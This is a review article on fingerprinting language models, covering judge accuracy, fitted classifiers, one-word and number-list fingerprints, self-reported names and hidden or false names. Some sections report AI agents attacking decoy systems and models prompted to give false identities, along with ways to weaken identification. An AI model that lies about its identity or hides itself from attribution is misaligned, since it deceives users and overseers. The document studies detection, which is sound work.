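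| Pair | Judge | Author to find | Judge's accuracy | Best simple rule | Judge's accuracy without surface style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 | Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Claude | 81.6% | Longer: 89.0% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude | 77.3% | Longer: 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek | 27.1% | Shorter: 89.0% | 50.3% |
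| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini | 76.2% | Longer: 52.9% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude | 7.8% | No docstring: 98.4% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, MiMo-V2-Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen | 41.3% | No type hints: 56.9% | 43.6% |

The best judge identified Claude Haiku's program 82% of the time, but always choosing the longer program would have been right 89% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because Barkhordar and Thapa picked the best rule after seeing the answers, while a judge needed prior knowledge that Haiku writes more than DeepSeek. Still, it shows that length alone could explain the judges' success.

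Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have relied almost entirely on length and documentation. It usually chose the longer, better documented program, and on 90% of the problems it picked the same program whether it was asked to find Claude's or DeepSeek's. This made it look good at finding Claude's programs and very bad at finding DeepSeek's.

For two pairs of models, every result was below chance. Three judges scored between 40% and 43% at telling Qwen from MiMo, Xiaomi's model. Only one judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, was tested on telling Claude Opus from Gemini Flash Lite. It identified Opus's program 7.8% of the time and Gemini's 31.1%.

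A judge that saw no difference between the programs would score about 50%, so GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 7.8% means it could tell them apart but attached the names the wrong way round. Its answers to the two questions support this, since it swapped the two authors on 68% of the problems and got both right on only 7%.

The likely reason is that the judge wrongly associated docstrings with the whole Claude family. Claude Haiku 4.5 put a docstring in 98% of its programs, but Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 257. Alternatively, the judge may have attributed the more polished program to the model it rated as stronger. Barkhordar and Thapa's design can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a feature that helps identify one model in a family can be evidence against another model in the same family.

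GPT-5.3-Codex found Gemini 2.5 Flash's program 76% of the time when the other program in the pair was GPT-5's, while no simple rule did better than 53%. GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have recognised one of the programs, but it may have been GPT-5's, since the two models belong to the same family. It could then have found Gemini's program by choosing the other one.

To see what the judges were using, Barkhordar and Thapa removed docstrings, comments and type hints, renamed variables to *v*0, *v*1 and so on, and standardised the layout. The programs still passed the same tests. Barkhordar and Thapa then retested 12 of their earlier results on these versions, including four in which a model had to identify its own program. Ten fell between 44% and 58%, not clearly different from chance, and the other two tracked a remaining difference in program length. GPT-5 picked its own program over Grok's 82%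 of the time before the changes and 45% afterwards, although its programs were still usually longer, so it had probably relied on the documentation.

This is better evidence than any explanation, because changing the text changed the answers. But Barkhordar and Thapa removed all the features at once, so they can't say which one each judge used. The margins of error reach up to 14 points from chance, so small effects could also remain. The programs were short, and most of the judges were small or fast models, so stronger models might do better.

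In an earlier version of the experiment, the prompt accidentally listed the authors' names in the same order as their programs, so judges could match them by order alone. Most judges scored 86% to 99%, and Barkhordar and Thapa discarded those results.

### Why a fitted classifier finds more

Some evidence remained after the surface style was removed. Barkhordar and Thapa also trained a classifier on labelled programs and gave it the same choice between two programs. On the cleaned-up code, it was right 93% to 96% of the time for pairs that included GPT-5, and 58% to 83% of the time for the others. No judge scored above 58% on the cleaned-up GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5's programs often had a different structure, which remained after the comments were removed. For example, a GPT-5 program that checked whether several lists had equal lengths still had its extra code for empty input.

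The classifier's main advantage is that it learns from labelled examples. GPT-5.3-Codex could tell Opus's code from Gemini's but swapped the names, so it identified Opus correctly only 7.8% of the time. Reversing its answers would have raised that to 92.2%, and a few labelled programs would have been enough to reveal the mistake. A prompted model can rely only on what it learned about each family in training, which may be out of date or true of a different tier.

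The second advantage is that a classifier can add up thousands of weak clues. Barkhordar and Thapa's classifier counted short sequences of two to five characters and used logistic regression, which gives each author *k* a score:

score(*k*) = *b*ₖ + Σ *w*ₖⱼ*x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ measures how prominent sequence *j* is in the program. The weight *w*ₖⱼ, learned from the labelled examples, measures how strongly that sequence points to author *k*, and *b*ₖ is a starting value. The classifier picks the author with the higher score.

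Many weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose a phrase appears in 30% of one family's texts and 20% of another's. Finding it multiplies the odds in favor of the first family by only 1.5, which is weak evidence. But if ten such phrases all appear, and they are independent, they multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Real clues overlap, so the gain is smaller in practice. An identifier that looks for a few striking features, like the ones it would list in an explanation, could miss all ten.

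A classifier also benefits from being tested on the same authors and the same kind of text it was trained on, and it can do badly when those change. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) show this in *Known By Their Actions* with models that browse the web for a user. They trained classifiers to recognise 14 models using only their clicks, scrolls, key presses and pauses on Wikipedia and Amazon. The easiest model to recognise had an F1 score of 96% on one set of tasks, and the average over all models and tasks was about 75%.

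The pauses between actions were the strongest clue. Adding random delays made the classifiers much worse, but they largely recovered after training on delayed sessions. Changing the harness, the software that connects the model to the browser, hurt accuracy more. A classifier trained on one harness was close to chance on another, although training on both brought the scores back to between 74% and 81%. The habits that Lugoloobi and colleagues measured therefore belong to a model in a particular harness, and a website would have to retrain its classifier to recognize the same model in a new one.

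A classifier's score measures how much evidence the outputs contain under known conditions, but prompted models can score higher. Fable 5.2 recognised the three large labs almost perfectly without any labelled examples, although the texts it read were much longer than the programs in the code test.

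## Does conversation help more than a single reply?

A conversation should help an identifier that asks the right questions. In Choi and colleagues' tests of casual conversation, most identifiers reportedly improved with more turns, but GPT and Claude models did not improve consistently. Carefully chosen questions work much better. Forty one-word answers, or a single list of numbers, can reveal the exact model more than 90% of the time. In those tests, however, a program identifies the model, and it needs samples from every candidate.

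### Casual conversation

Choi and colleagues told each identifier that it was talking to another AI and asked it to gather subtle clues about its partner's identity over one, two or three turns, each consisting of a message and its reply. The identifier could ask about its partner's views or general abilities, but not its partner's name or developer. After each turn it chose from GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and "Cannot Identify". Each pair of models held 20 conversations.

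The paper reports that most identifiers succeeded more often as the number of turns increased. But the chart it cites for this shows only the results after the third turn, and it gives no figures for the change from one turn to the next. These results are also hard to compare with the single-reply ones, because the list of families was different and the new prompt let identifiers use style, reasoning and formatting together.

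Choi and colleagues suggest that GPT and Claude, as more complex models, may overthink, abandoning a correct first guess when later turns give conflicting signals. This is possible, but the rest of the evidence doesn't favour it. If overthinking were the problem, the stronger reasoner in each family should have been less accurate in conversation, but it was more accurate. DeepSeek R1 also reasons at length, and the paper doesn't list DeepSeek among the exceptions.

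A simpler explanation for the GPT models is that they may favour the answer "GPT" whatever they read, and would still do so after three turns. In the single-reply test, they were almost never right about any family but their own. This explanation fits the Claude models less well, since they did recognise some code from other families. The test could also have missed a real improvement, because with only 20 conversations the margin of error for one pair of models is about 20 percentage points.

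Choi and colleagues don't report how often the identifiers changed a right guess to a wrong one, or the reverse. They could check their explanation by counting these changes, since the identifiers guessed after every turn.

### Ten guesses instead of one

The main measure in this experiment is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* guesses is right. If an identifier was right in *c* of *n* conversations, then

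pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Choi and colleagues took the measure from research on writing code, where it makes sense. If a model writes ten programs, tests can show which one works, so one success is enough. Nothing tells an identifier which of its ten guesses is right, and in a real conversation it has to commit to one.

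The difference is large. With 5 correct guesses in 20, pass@1 is 25%, but pass@10 is 1 − 3,003/184,756, or about 98%.

| Correct guesses in 20 conversations | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 60% | 89% |
| 5 | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| 10 | 50% | 98% | almost 100% |

Three correct guesses in 20 is slightly worse than guessing at random among the six names. Random guessing would give an average pass@10 of 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or 84%. An identifier that always answered "GPT" would score 100% for GPT and zero for the other five families, an average of 17%. Neither method uses any information about the partner, but random guessing scores far higher on pass@10 because its guesses vary.

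An identifier that could hold 20 conversations with the same partner would do better to take its most frequent answer. If it guessed correctly 5 times and answered "GPT" the other 15, its most frequent answer would be "GPT", which is wrong. So of these figures, only pass@1 is a useful measure of how well a model identifies its partner.

### What makes a question useful

A question is useful for identifying a model if that model answers it the same way every time and other models answer it differently. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) describes two kinds of question that fail this test. A model asked repeatedly for a romantic poem can write very different ones, and every model gives much the same reply when asked who won a particular Nobel Prize. Small talk probably has both problems, since some of it is open-ended and some of it has a standard polite answer.

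One method uses a language model to write questions that require a fixed series of trade-offs, such as comparing products for a user with particular needs. It then puts the same questions to every candidate model, has each candidate continue the target's reply, and asks follow-up questions based on that reply. It selects the candidate whose responses are most similar to the target's. This picked the right model from 27 candidates 80.6% of the time, even though the targets ran under 18 different system prompts.

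Another approach is to ask for answers short enough for a program to count. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, eight times each. Asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time, and in 28 of the 96 categories a single answer made up at least 80% of all replies. A model that departs from the consensus tends to do so again in the same way, so its unusual answers may still help identify it despite this agreement.

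### Forty one-word answers

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used these departures to identify 94 of the models. Each model's profile is a record of how often it gave each answer to each question. To identify an unknown model, a program collects its answers and scores every candidate *m*:

score(*m*) = Σ log [ (*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*) ]

The sum runs over the answers. For each one, *n* is the number of times candidate *m* gave that answer to that question in its profile, *N* is the number of times it answered the question, and *V* is the number of different answers the models together gave, plus one. The fraction estimates how likely the candidate is to give that answer. The added 0.1 stops a single answer missing from a candidate's profile from ruling that candidate out. The program picks the candidate with the highest score. This is a naive Bayes classifier, "naive" because it treats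 the answers as independent.

Suppose that, when asked to name a smell, model A said "lavender" five times and "petrichor" three times, while model B said "lavender" all eight times. (These counts are invented, with *V* set to 20.) The estimated probability of "petrichor" is 3.1/10 for A and 0.1/10 for B, so that answer multiplies the odds of A over B by 31. "Lavender" favours B by a factor of only 1.6, so one "petrichor" can outweigh seven "lavender" answers.

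Parikh built the profiles from six of each model's eight answers per question and used the other two for testing. The table shows how often the program was right.

| Questions | Exact model, one answer each | Exact model, two answers each | Family, one answer each | Family, two answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 53.0% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% | 63.6% | 76.2% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% | 84.9% | 94.1% |
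| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 99.1% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

A random guess would name the exact model 1.1% of the time. For families, a fairer baseline is always answering "GPT", which would be right 17% of the time because 16 of the 94 models are GPT models. With few questions, most mistakes named the wrong family, but with all 96 questions, the only remaining mistakes were between models in the same family.

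The total number of answers matters more than the choice of questions. Ten questions selected for how well they separate the models reached 81% with two answers each, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. But when Parikh repeated the selection on a different half of the data, only four of the ten questions (bird, dessert, landmark and reptile) were selected again.

Accuracy also depends on how the program scores the answers. With 40 answers, naive Bayes was right 92% of the time, while counting matches with each model's most common answers was right 76% of the time. Different models often share their most common answers, so counting matches discards much of the useful evidence.

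### Does it work outside the original data?

The profiles and the test answers came from the same collection runs, so Parikh also tried the method under other conditions. Fourteen of the models answered 31 questions again on a later day, with and without a system prompt:

| Condition | Two answers each | Four answers each |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 98% | 100% |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 89% | 94% |
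| "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." | 86% | 91% |

A short system prompt changes some answers, but asking more questions largely makes up for it. The prompts tested were mild, and one that gave the model a strong personality might have a larger effect. The fingerprints also seem stable for at least a few weeks. On 89% of questions, a model's most common answer was the same as in its original run, up to three months earlier.

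In a blind test on ten models running on another company's servers, the program identified all ten using all the questions and eight using only the best twenty. Ten models is a small sample, and some of the reference answers may have come from the same servers.

A larger check used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies that host models. Parikh tested 96 hosted versions of 13 open models, and 92 matched their labels. One version offered as Llama 4 Maverick instead matched Google's Gemma 4 31B, while Maverick ranked 91st out of 94. Two other pieces of evidence support this result. The model called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and the bills for three test messages listed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, the same counts as for Gemma 4, while Maverick's other hosts counted 15, 40 and 21.

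A mismatch can occur even if the host hasn't swapped the model. A version of Kimi K2.5 matched the older Kimi K2, but so did K2.5 from other hosts when Parikh turned its reasoning off. The remaining two cases are unresolved.

### A list of numbers in a single reply

Parikh started a new conversation for each question, so forty answers took forty conversations. A partner who asked all forty in one chat might get different answers, because the model would see its earlier ones. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for separate conversations by collecting many choices in one reply. They asked models for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355, each picked on instinct and without tools. The prompts were in Chinese, Japanese or English, and the final dataset has 5,036 lists from 51 models.

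They then trained a classifier with two parts. One part uses 944 statistics about a list, such as how often each number and each final digit appears and how large the jumps between neighbours are. The other is a small neural network that processes the numbers in order and relates each one to those before it. A final step combines the two parts' predictions, with weights that depend on the confidence of each prediction.

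The classifier named the exact model from a single list of numbers 92.7% of the time and the developer 97.6%. Always naming the most common model would have been right 13% of the time. Removing the part of the classifier that reads the numbers in order lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, so most of the evidence was in the statistics. Using only the first 32 numbers lowered accuracy much more, to 50.3%.

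Combining four lists from the same model raised accuracy to 97.1% for identifying the exact model and 100% for identifying the developer. The 5,867 groups of lists tested reuse the same 756 lists, so the 100% figure is less certain than it would be with that many independent groups.

A bigger concern is that Meng and colleagues collected the lists through several interfaces without controlling the system prompts, reasoning modes or earlier conversation. They also split each model's lists at random between training and testing. If most of one model's lists came through a particular website, the classifier could have learned the effects of that website's settings along with the model's own tendencies. Accuracy might therefore be lower for the same model in a new setting, which they did not test.

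Still, the result shows that the number of turns is a poor measure of how much a conversation reveals, because a single turn is enough with the right question.

### Why arbitrary choices reveal more than opinions

A model's choice of reptile reveals more about which model it is than its view of an election does, partly because language models are bad at choosing randomly. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for things like a random number, a city or a coin flip, in four languages. For a typical question, a model gave its most common answer 71% of the time. Two halves of one model's answers were about ten times more alike than the answers of two different models. Bruckner attributes these habits to the training data, the post-training and the way each model splits text into tokens.

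Developers also have good reasons to shape a model's answers about an election, and several may aim for the same balanced reply. Accidental differences from training are more likely to remain in its choice of reptile, which developers have little reason to shape.

The number of possible answers also matters. Suppose a model's opinion on an issue can be for, against or balanced. Four such questions have only 81 possible combinations of answers, which is too few to separate 94 models even if every model were perfectly consistent. A question like "Name a poet" can have dozens of answers. A program can also count one-word answers exactly, whereas someone has to interpret an opinion spread over several paragraphs.

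This comparison is indirect, because none of these experiments tested opinions and arbitrary choices on the same models. The two categories also overlap, since Bruckner's questions included a favourite number and a favourite colour, which are opinions of a sort. It seems to matter that the answer is short and that nothing pushes different models towards the same one.

### The need for reference samples

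All of these methods compare the target with known samples or live replies from each candidate. If the true model isn't among the candidates, Parikh's program will pick the most similar candidate. Parikh did not test a "none of these" option.

This makes the family scores in *Forty Questions* look better than they would be for a new model. When the program identified the right family, it had usually identified the exact model, whose profile it already had. Bruckner ran a harder test by removing each model from the reference data and assigning it to the family of its nearest neighbour. That was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. A better scoring method might improve on this, since the naive Bayes score beat Bruckner's distance measure in Parikh's comparison. But Bruckner's result suggests that related models share only some of their arbitrary habits, and that a newly released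 model would often be hard to assign to a family.

The same requirement limits what a language model could do with these questions. The answer "petrichor" is useful only with data on which models tend to give it. A language model's training data might include a few such facts, especially about older models, but is unlikely to include the answer frequencies of 94 models. With a table of reference answers and a way to run the calculation, a language model could do exactly what Parikh's program does.

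### Do language models think of these questions themselves?

The closest evidence comes from imitation games run by Mitropolsky and colleagues, in which a model (the identifier) could ask its partner anything to find out whether the partner was a copy of itself. Extra turns helped strong identifiers but not a weak one. In 88.5% of the 2,817 games whose questions they analysed, the identifier asked about identity, style, formatting or similar traits, and in 62.6% it asked at least one question about subjects such as mathematics, logic, science or facts.

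They did not count requests for arbitrary choices separately, so either group could include some. In most of the published examples, the identifier asks its partner to describe itself, such as by naming its favourite thing about being an AI. One identifier did ask its partner to complete a sentence in whatever way came to mind first, which resembles asking for a random word. But the sentence was about being an AI, and the identifier had to interpret a free-text reply.

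In an older experiment, described in *Hide and Seek* (Iourovitski, Sharma and Talwar, 2024), an "Auditor" model wrote a prompt for several other models, two of which were from the same family. A "Detective" model read the replies and tried to find the matching pair. The Auditor then received the replies and the result, and wrote a new prompt. After some practice rounds, the Detective found the right pair 72% of the time. This task is easier than naming a family because it only requires noticing that two replies are alike.

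Even with this feedback, the Auditor's successful prompts were long and elaborate. One asked for a 20-line Shakespearean poem with at least six metaphors, and another for a theory about the social life of an imaginary insect. When its prompts failed, the Auditor planned to look at subtler features of style and reasoning. None of the prompts Iourovitski and colleagues published asks for an arbitrary choice. The models they used are now more than two years old, so current ones might do better.

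More recent systems also use model-written questions, but other software chooses which ones to ask. In *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B wrote 50 questions in categories set by the researchers, and a separate program learned by trial and error which ones to use. *CAPTA* (2026) selects multiple-choice questions by how differently the candidate models answer them.

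None of these experiments shows a language model coming up with arbitrary-choice questions on its own. Researchers could test this fairly easily by telling an identifier to find out its partner's family by any means except asking directly, then counting how often it requests random words or numbers. Choi and colleagues' rules already allowed such requests, though the instruction to keep the conversation casual probably discouraged them. A second version could give the identifier a table of reference answers, to show whether it fails because it doesn't think of the question or because it doesn't know what the answer means.

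## Does identification survive a hidden or false name?

Hiding a model's name removes one clue to its identity but need not change how it writes. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of a false name in *Say Shibboleth*, where they told models to claim to be a different model. The accuracy of identification by stated name fell from 95% to 8%, while that of a trained classifier that used only the writing fell from 81% to 77%. Nobody seems to have tested whether a language model that saw both the false name and the writing would base its identification on the writing.

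### What each kind of concealment removes

An identifier may not have its partner's true name because nobody has mentioned it, because a system prompt forbids the partner to reveal it, or because a system prompt gives the partner a false one.

| Situation | What the identifier loses | What it can still use | What may mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name given | A stated name, unless it can ask for one | Style, preferences, arbitrary choices | Its own favourite answers |
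| Name forbidden | The self-report, if the partner obeys | The same, and the way the partner declines to answer | Other instructions in the same prompt |
| False name supplied | The true self-report | The same as when no name is given | The false name, and other instructions in the same prompt |

Most of the experiments on language models as identifiers give no name. In the conversations run by Choi and colleagues, the identifier wasn't allowed to ask for its partner's name, but the partner could still volunteer it.

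Forbidding a model to give its name affects only a few words of its output. The model can comply without changing its punctuation, sentence length or stated preferences. The ban may even add a clue if model families decline the question in different ways, though there is very little evidence on how their refusals differ.

A false name makes identification harder than a hidden one does because it adds misleading evidence. It often comes with a new role or tone, which can change the model's style even if the name alone doesn't. A prompt that tells the model to write like the family it claims to be is a separate, harder test.

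### How often models get their own name wrong

Models' self-reports are unreliable even when nobody is trying to deceive. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan asked each of 25 models "What model are you?" ten times through its API.

| Answer | Share of 250 replies |
|---|---|
| The exact model | 8.0% |
| The right generation or series | 12.8% |
| Only the right developer or family | 43.6% |
| A wrong model from the right developer | 10.4% |
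| A wrong developer | 25.2% |

The low figure of 8% is for identifying the exact model, while the figure for identifying the developer is about 75%, the sum of the first four rows.

All 20 exact answers came from two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax-M3. Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5 in all ten replies, and DeepSeek V4 Flash called itself GPT-4o mini in all ten. Asking again is therefore a poor check, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

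A model may depend on its system prompt for its name. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o disclosed a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", and the prompts of other chat products began similarly. The same model may get no such prompt through an API.

A model may also answer correctly just by repeating hidden text. Parikh was billed for 181 input tokens for a one-line question to MiniMax M3, but only 12 for the same question to GPT-4o. Different ways of splitting text into tokens can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so extra text was probably added before the question. If that text named the model and was also present in the *CAPTA* test, it would explain MiniMax's perfect score.

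Two informal sweeps in 2026 tried to avoid this problem by leaving out hosts that appeared to add hidden text. The smaller sweep covered 102 models, with 56 queries to each in English and Chinese. Either 36 or 38 of the models gave another model's name at least once (the write-up has both figures). The larger sweep asked 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, and about 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once.

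Those shares depend heavily on how many times each model was asked. A model that gave a wrong name 1% of the time, independently on each occasion, would have a 43% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁶) of doing so at least once in 56 answers, and a 96% chance in the 320 answers that the larger sweep collected from each model. The larger sweep's error rates are more useful. About 8% of all answers gave a wrong name, but the typical model did so less than 1% of the time, so most models are nearly always right and a minority are wrong often enough to raise the average. In the smaller sweep, which also counted names in the models' written reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale named another model in 77% of its replies and Kimi K2.5 in 39%.

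The name a model gives can also depend on the language of the question. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while Qwen2.5 models often gave them in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. An identifier that asks in only one language may get a confident answer that the same model would contradict in another.

Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude, and nearly all of those given by Kimi K2 and K2.5 were Claude. Distillation is one possible cause. Weak identifiers also guess these two names by default, so a false self-report can appear to confirm a bad guess. A less famous name may be better evidence, because almost no model in the larger sweep agreed that it was Mistral or Llama when asked leading questions of the form "Are you X?"

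Both sweeps relied on automatic methods to pick out the claimed names, and mostly on single exchanges, so the exact percentages are rough.

Sometimes the self-report is right and the official label is wrong, as with the "Llama 4 Maverick" that called itself Gemma 4. Two other hosts' versions of Maverick named Llama and Meta every time. The company running the mislabelled one replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the billing evidence. Another host's model named DeepSeek in its replies, but its reasoning listed an instruction saying Google had trained it. Parikh treats that as weak evidence, because models often invent instructions when asked about them.

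### Questions that draw out a wrong name

If a model is banned from saying who it is, an identifier could try asking indirectly. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested indirect questions on 16 models, although its aim was to find traces of distillation. One prompt asked the model to complete a sentence for an imaginary museum exhibit about who had developed it. Another asked which organisation a film detective would accuse of making it. Three of the 12 prompts included images. If a model dodged the question, another model asked up to three follow-ups, each more direct than the last.

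Some models often named the wrong developer. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, or 96% counting hedged and fictional claims. The figures for Qwen3.5-Plus were 74% and 92%. The rates for GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 were close to zero. The false claims mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

These rates are a poor guide to how the models would answer if asked directly. Several prompts invited a story, and a model whose detective points to OpenAI may only be continuing the story. The judge was another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Krishna and Jain checked some of its verdicts and found it inconsistent about which claims were direct. A low score also doesn't mean that a model named itself correctly, because evasive answers lowered the score too.

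Still, the results suggest that a clever question is not a reliable way to identify a model, because it may draw a wrong name from a model that would otherwise decline to answer. The rate of direct false claims also changes quickly between releases. It fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

### Giving a model a new name

In another informal test, someone sent ten models and variants the message "You are Aria, who are you?" Six took the name. GLM-4.7 and Ernie 5.0 also took it, after reasoning about whether to. Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning and the standard version of Grok 4.1 refused it.

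Several models that accepted the name still gave their real developer. GPT-5.2 said it was Aria, created by OpenAI, and DeepSeek V3.2 and the ordinary version of Claude Opus 4.5 likewise named their real developers. Because the developer's name is almost enough to identify the family, an identifier that gets an unfamiliar name should ask who made the model.

The test has serious limits. It used one message per model, with no reported repeats, and the name came from the user rather than from a system prompt. Aria was a poor neutral name because Opera once used it for the assistant in its web browser. Grok 4.1 "corrected" the user by saying that Aria was an Anthropic model. Extended reasoning doesn't explain which models refused, since Claude refused with it and Grok without it. Above all, Aria isn't a rival model family, so the test can't show how readily a model would claim to be GPT.

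The effect of a false name seems to depend on how the prompt presents it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes anecdotal tests in which stating a realistic identity as fact in the system prompt could change what a model treated as its own identity. "Pretend you are Qwen" produced only role play, and the model returned to its original identity when told it could stop. Inviting a conversation partner to stop role-playing might therefore expose a name adopted as part of the role, but is less likely to work if the model treats the name as its own.

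### A false name with the style left alone

Pasquini and colleagues studied AI agents that were trying to break into decoy computer systems. The systems prompted each agent for its model's name and required it to write some ordinary prose, so the researchers had a stated name and a writing sample from the same model.

The names agents gave were unreliable even when nobody had told them to lie. Across 15 models, 89% of runs included the true name, but 32% included at least one false name, and a quarter included both. The false names were often those of retired models. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at least once to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

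In the main concealment test, the researchers gave six of the models a system prompt that banned any mention of their name, version or maker and supplied a false name to use. The models gave the false name in 92% of runs and their own in 8%. The table shows how often each kind of evidence identified the exact model.

| Evidence | No instruction about the name | Told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|
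| Stated name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing style | 81% | 77% |

The prompt changed the model's claimed identity but did not ask it to write differently, and its style stayed almost the same. This is good evidence that a false name alone does little to hide a model from a trained classifier.

However, the 77% figure may not hold in other settings. The classifier had access to labelled samples of all six models' writing on the same system, and every run had the same goal. In the larger test on that system, with 15 models and seven kinds of task, style alone identified the right model only 54% of the time.

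The false names also belonged to models that were missing from the classifier's reference samples, so the classifier could misclassify the style but could never output the false name. A language model reading the same exchange could give the false name as its answer.

### Weighing a name against style

Bayes' rule shows how an identifier should combine the two kinds of evidence. Take an invented case in which the partner is either Claude or GPT, with equal odds beforehand. The partner says that it is Claude, and a real Claude model is three times as likely as a GPT model to say so. But its style is 20 times as likely to come from GPT. The odds of Claude to GPT are then

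1 × 3 × (1/20) = 3/20

and the probability that the partner is Claude is 3/(3 + 20), or about 13%. The claim has helped, since the style alone would have left Claude at about 5%, but GPT is still much more likely.

The result depends on the strength of each piece of evidence and on how common the two families were to begin with:

| Invented case | Probability of Claude |
|---|---|
| As above | 13% |
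| GPT models are just as likely to claim to be Claude | 5% |
| The style is only twice as likely to come from GPT | 60% |
| Claude was nine times as common as GPT beforehand | 57% |

So it can be reasonable to believe the name a model gives even when its style suggests another family, if the style is weak evidence or the claimed family is much more common. The calculation also assumes that the name and the style are independent once the family is known. This assumption fails if the prompt that supplies the name also changes how the model writes.

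Pasquini and colleagues' standard method accepted any valid name an agent stated and classified by style only if there was none, so its accuracy fell to 8% when the agents lied. The researchers suggest accepting a name only if the classifier has samples of that model's writing, and this change raised accuracy to 79%. But it worked because all the false names belonged to models without samples. An agent that falsely claimed to be one of the 15 known models would still have fooled the method.

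### Changed prompts and new agent software

Trained methods also have to cope with changes unrelated to the name. Yan, Huang and Duan tested this with multiple-choice questions about arbitrary preferences. Their program removes options that every model picks, so that the models give their second choices. Asked to pick a shape for the tokens in a board game, four models each chose a meeple (a small wooden figure) 20 times out of 20. Without that option, GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always chose a knight, Claude Sonnet 5 a thimble, Gemini 3.7 Flash a cone and Kimi K2.6 a car.

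The program identifies a model by comparing the model's choices with those in reference samples, using much the same calculation as Parikh's. The accuracies below are for identifying the exact model.

| Condition | Candidate models | Answers used | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as the reference samples | 25 | 5 | 91.7% |
| Same conditions as the reference samples | 25 | 10 | 99.0% |
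| Four different agent programs | 7 | 10 | 94.1% |
| Four different agent programs | 7 | 30 | 99.7% |
| During a weather task, with samples from a neutral task | 7 | 10 | 99.1% |
| During a flight task, with samples from a neutral task | 7 | 10 | 98.9% |

An agent program is the software that gives a model its tools and surrounding instructions, and each of the four did this differently. Accuracy fell most in OpenClaw, which warns the model that outside content is untrusted. In OpenClaw, the method identified Claude Sonnet 5 from ten answers 67.1% of the time, compared with 100% in Hermes, another agent program. With 30 answers, the OpenClaw figure rose to 96.5%. The warning changed some of the model's choices, but enough stayed the same for the method to usually identify it from 30 answers.

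Changing the format of the questions lowered accuracy more. When the seven models received ten questions in a single message but the reference samples came from questions asked one at a time, accuracy was 87%, and it fell to 73% with a second batch of ten. When the reference samples were collected in the same batch format, accuracy with two batches was 99.7%. A model's preferences evidently change with the format of the questions, so reference samples should match the real conditions as closely as possible.

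The method can also reject a model it has no samples of, which matters if a false name hides an unfamiliar model. It was tested on 20 known and five unknown models. When allowed to reject about 5% of the known models by mistake, it rejected about 90% of the unknown ones and correctly named about 95% of the known ones.

None of these tests told a model to hide its name or use another. The nearest equivalent is Parikh's "Ava" prompt, which lowered the one-word method's accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points. Pasquini and colleagues' classifier lost less accuracy when a model lied about its identity, but the two methods are too different to compare closely.

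Instructions about how to write or what to produce can reduce identification accuracy much more. Parikh cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which one sentence about tone in the system prompt cut the score for detecting copies of a model from 0.978 to 0.547. Modarres and colleagues found that their classifiers did much worse on tightly constrained tasks, such as rewriting a text, because the model had fewer choices to make.

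A strong persona doesn't erase all the differences between models. G. and Lindsey told several models to adopt the same persona, either a pirate or a scientist, and had each model read its own text and the others'. Each model's next-word predictions were less uncertain on its own text than on another model's, even when all the models wrote as pirates.

### What language models do when names are removed

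The political analyses Dietrich collected provide the most direct evidence on whether a language model can identify model families when names are hidden, because all four families wrote under the same system prompt and Dietrich removed identifying names from the material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about 70% of the time without examples and 99.6% of the time with 40 labelled examples.

Llama 3.3 did far worse. Its accuracy was about 20% to 24% without examples, no better than guessing among four names, and 39% with them. The texts contained enough evidence to identify nearly every author, but the other identifier needed examples to use it fully, and Llama 3.3 could barely use it even with examples.

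One easily spotted piece of that evidence was GPT-5.2's repeated use of the phrase "not verifiable as stated", which remains in the text when researchers remove names. Dietrich concludes that hiding a model's identity completely would also require rewriting its output.

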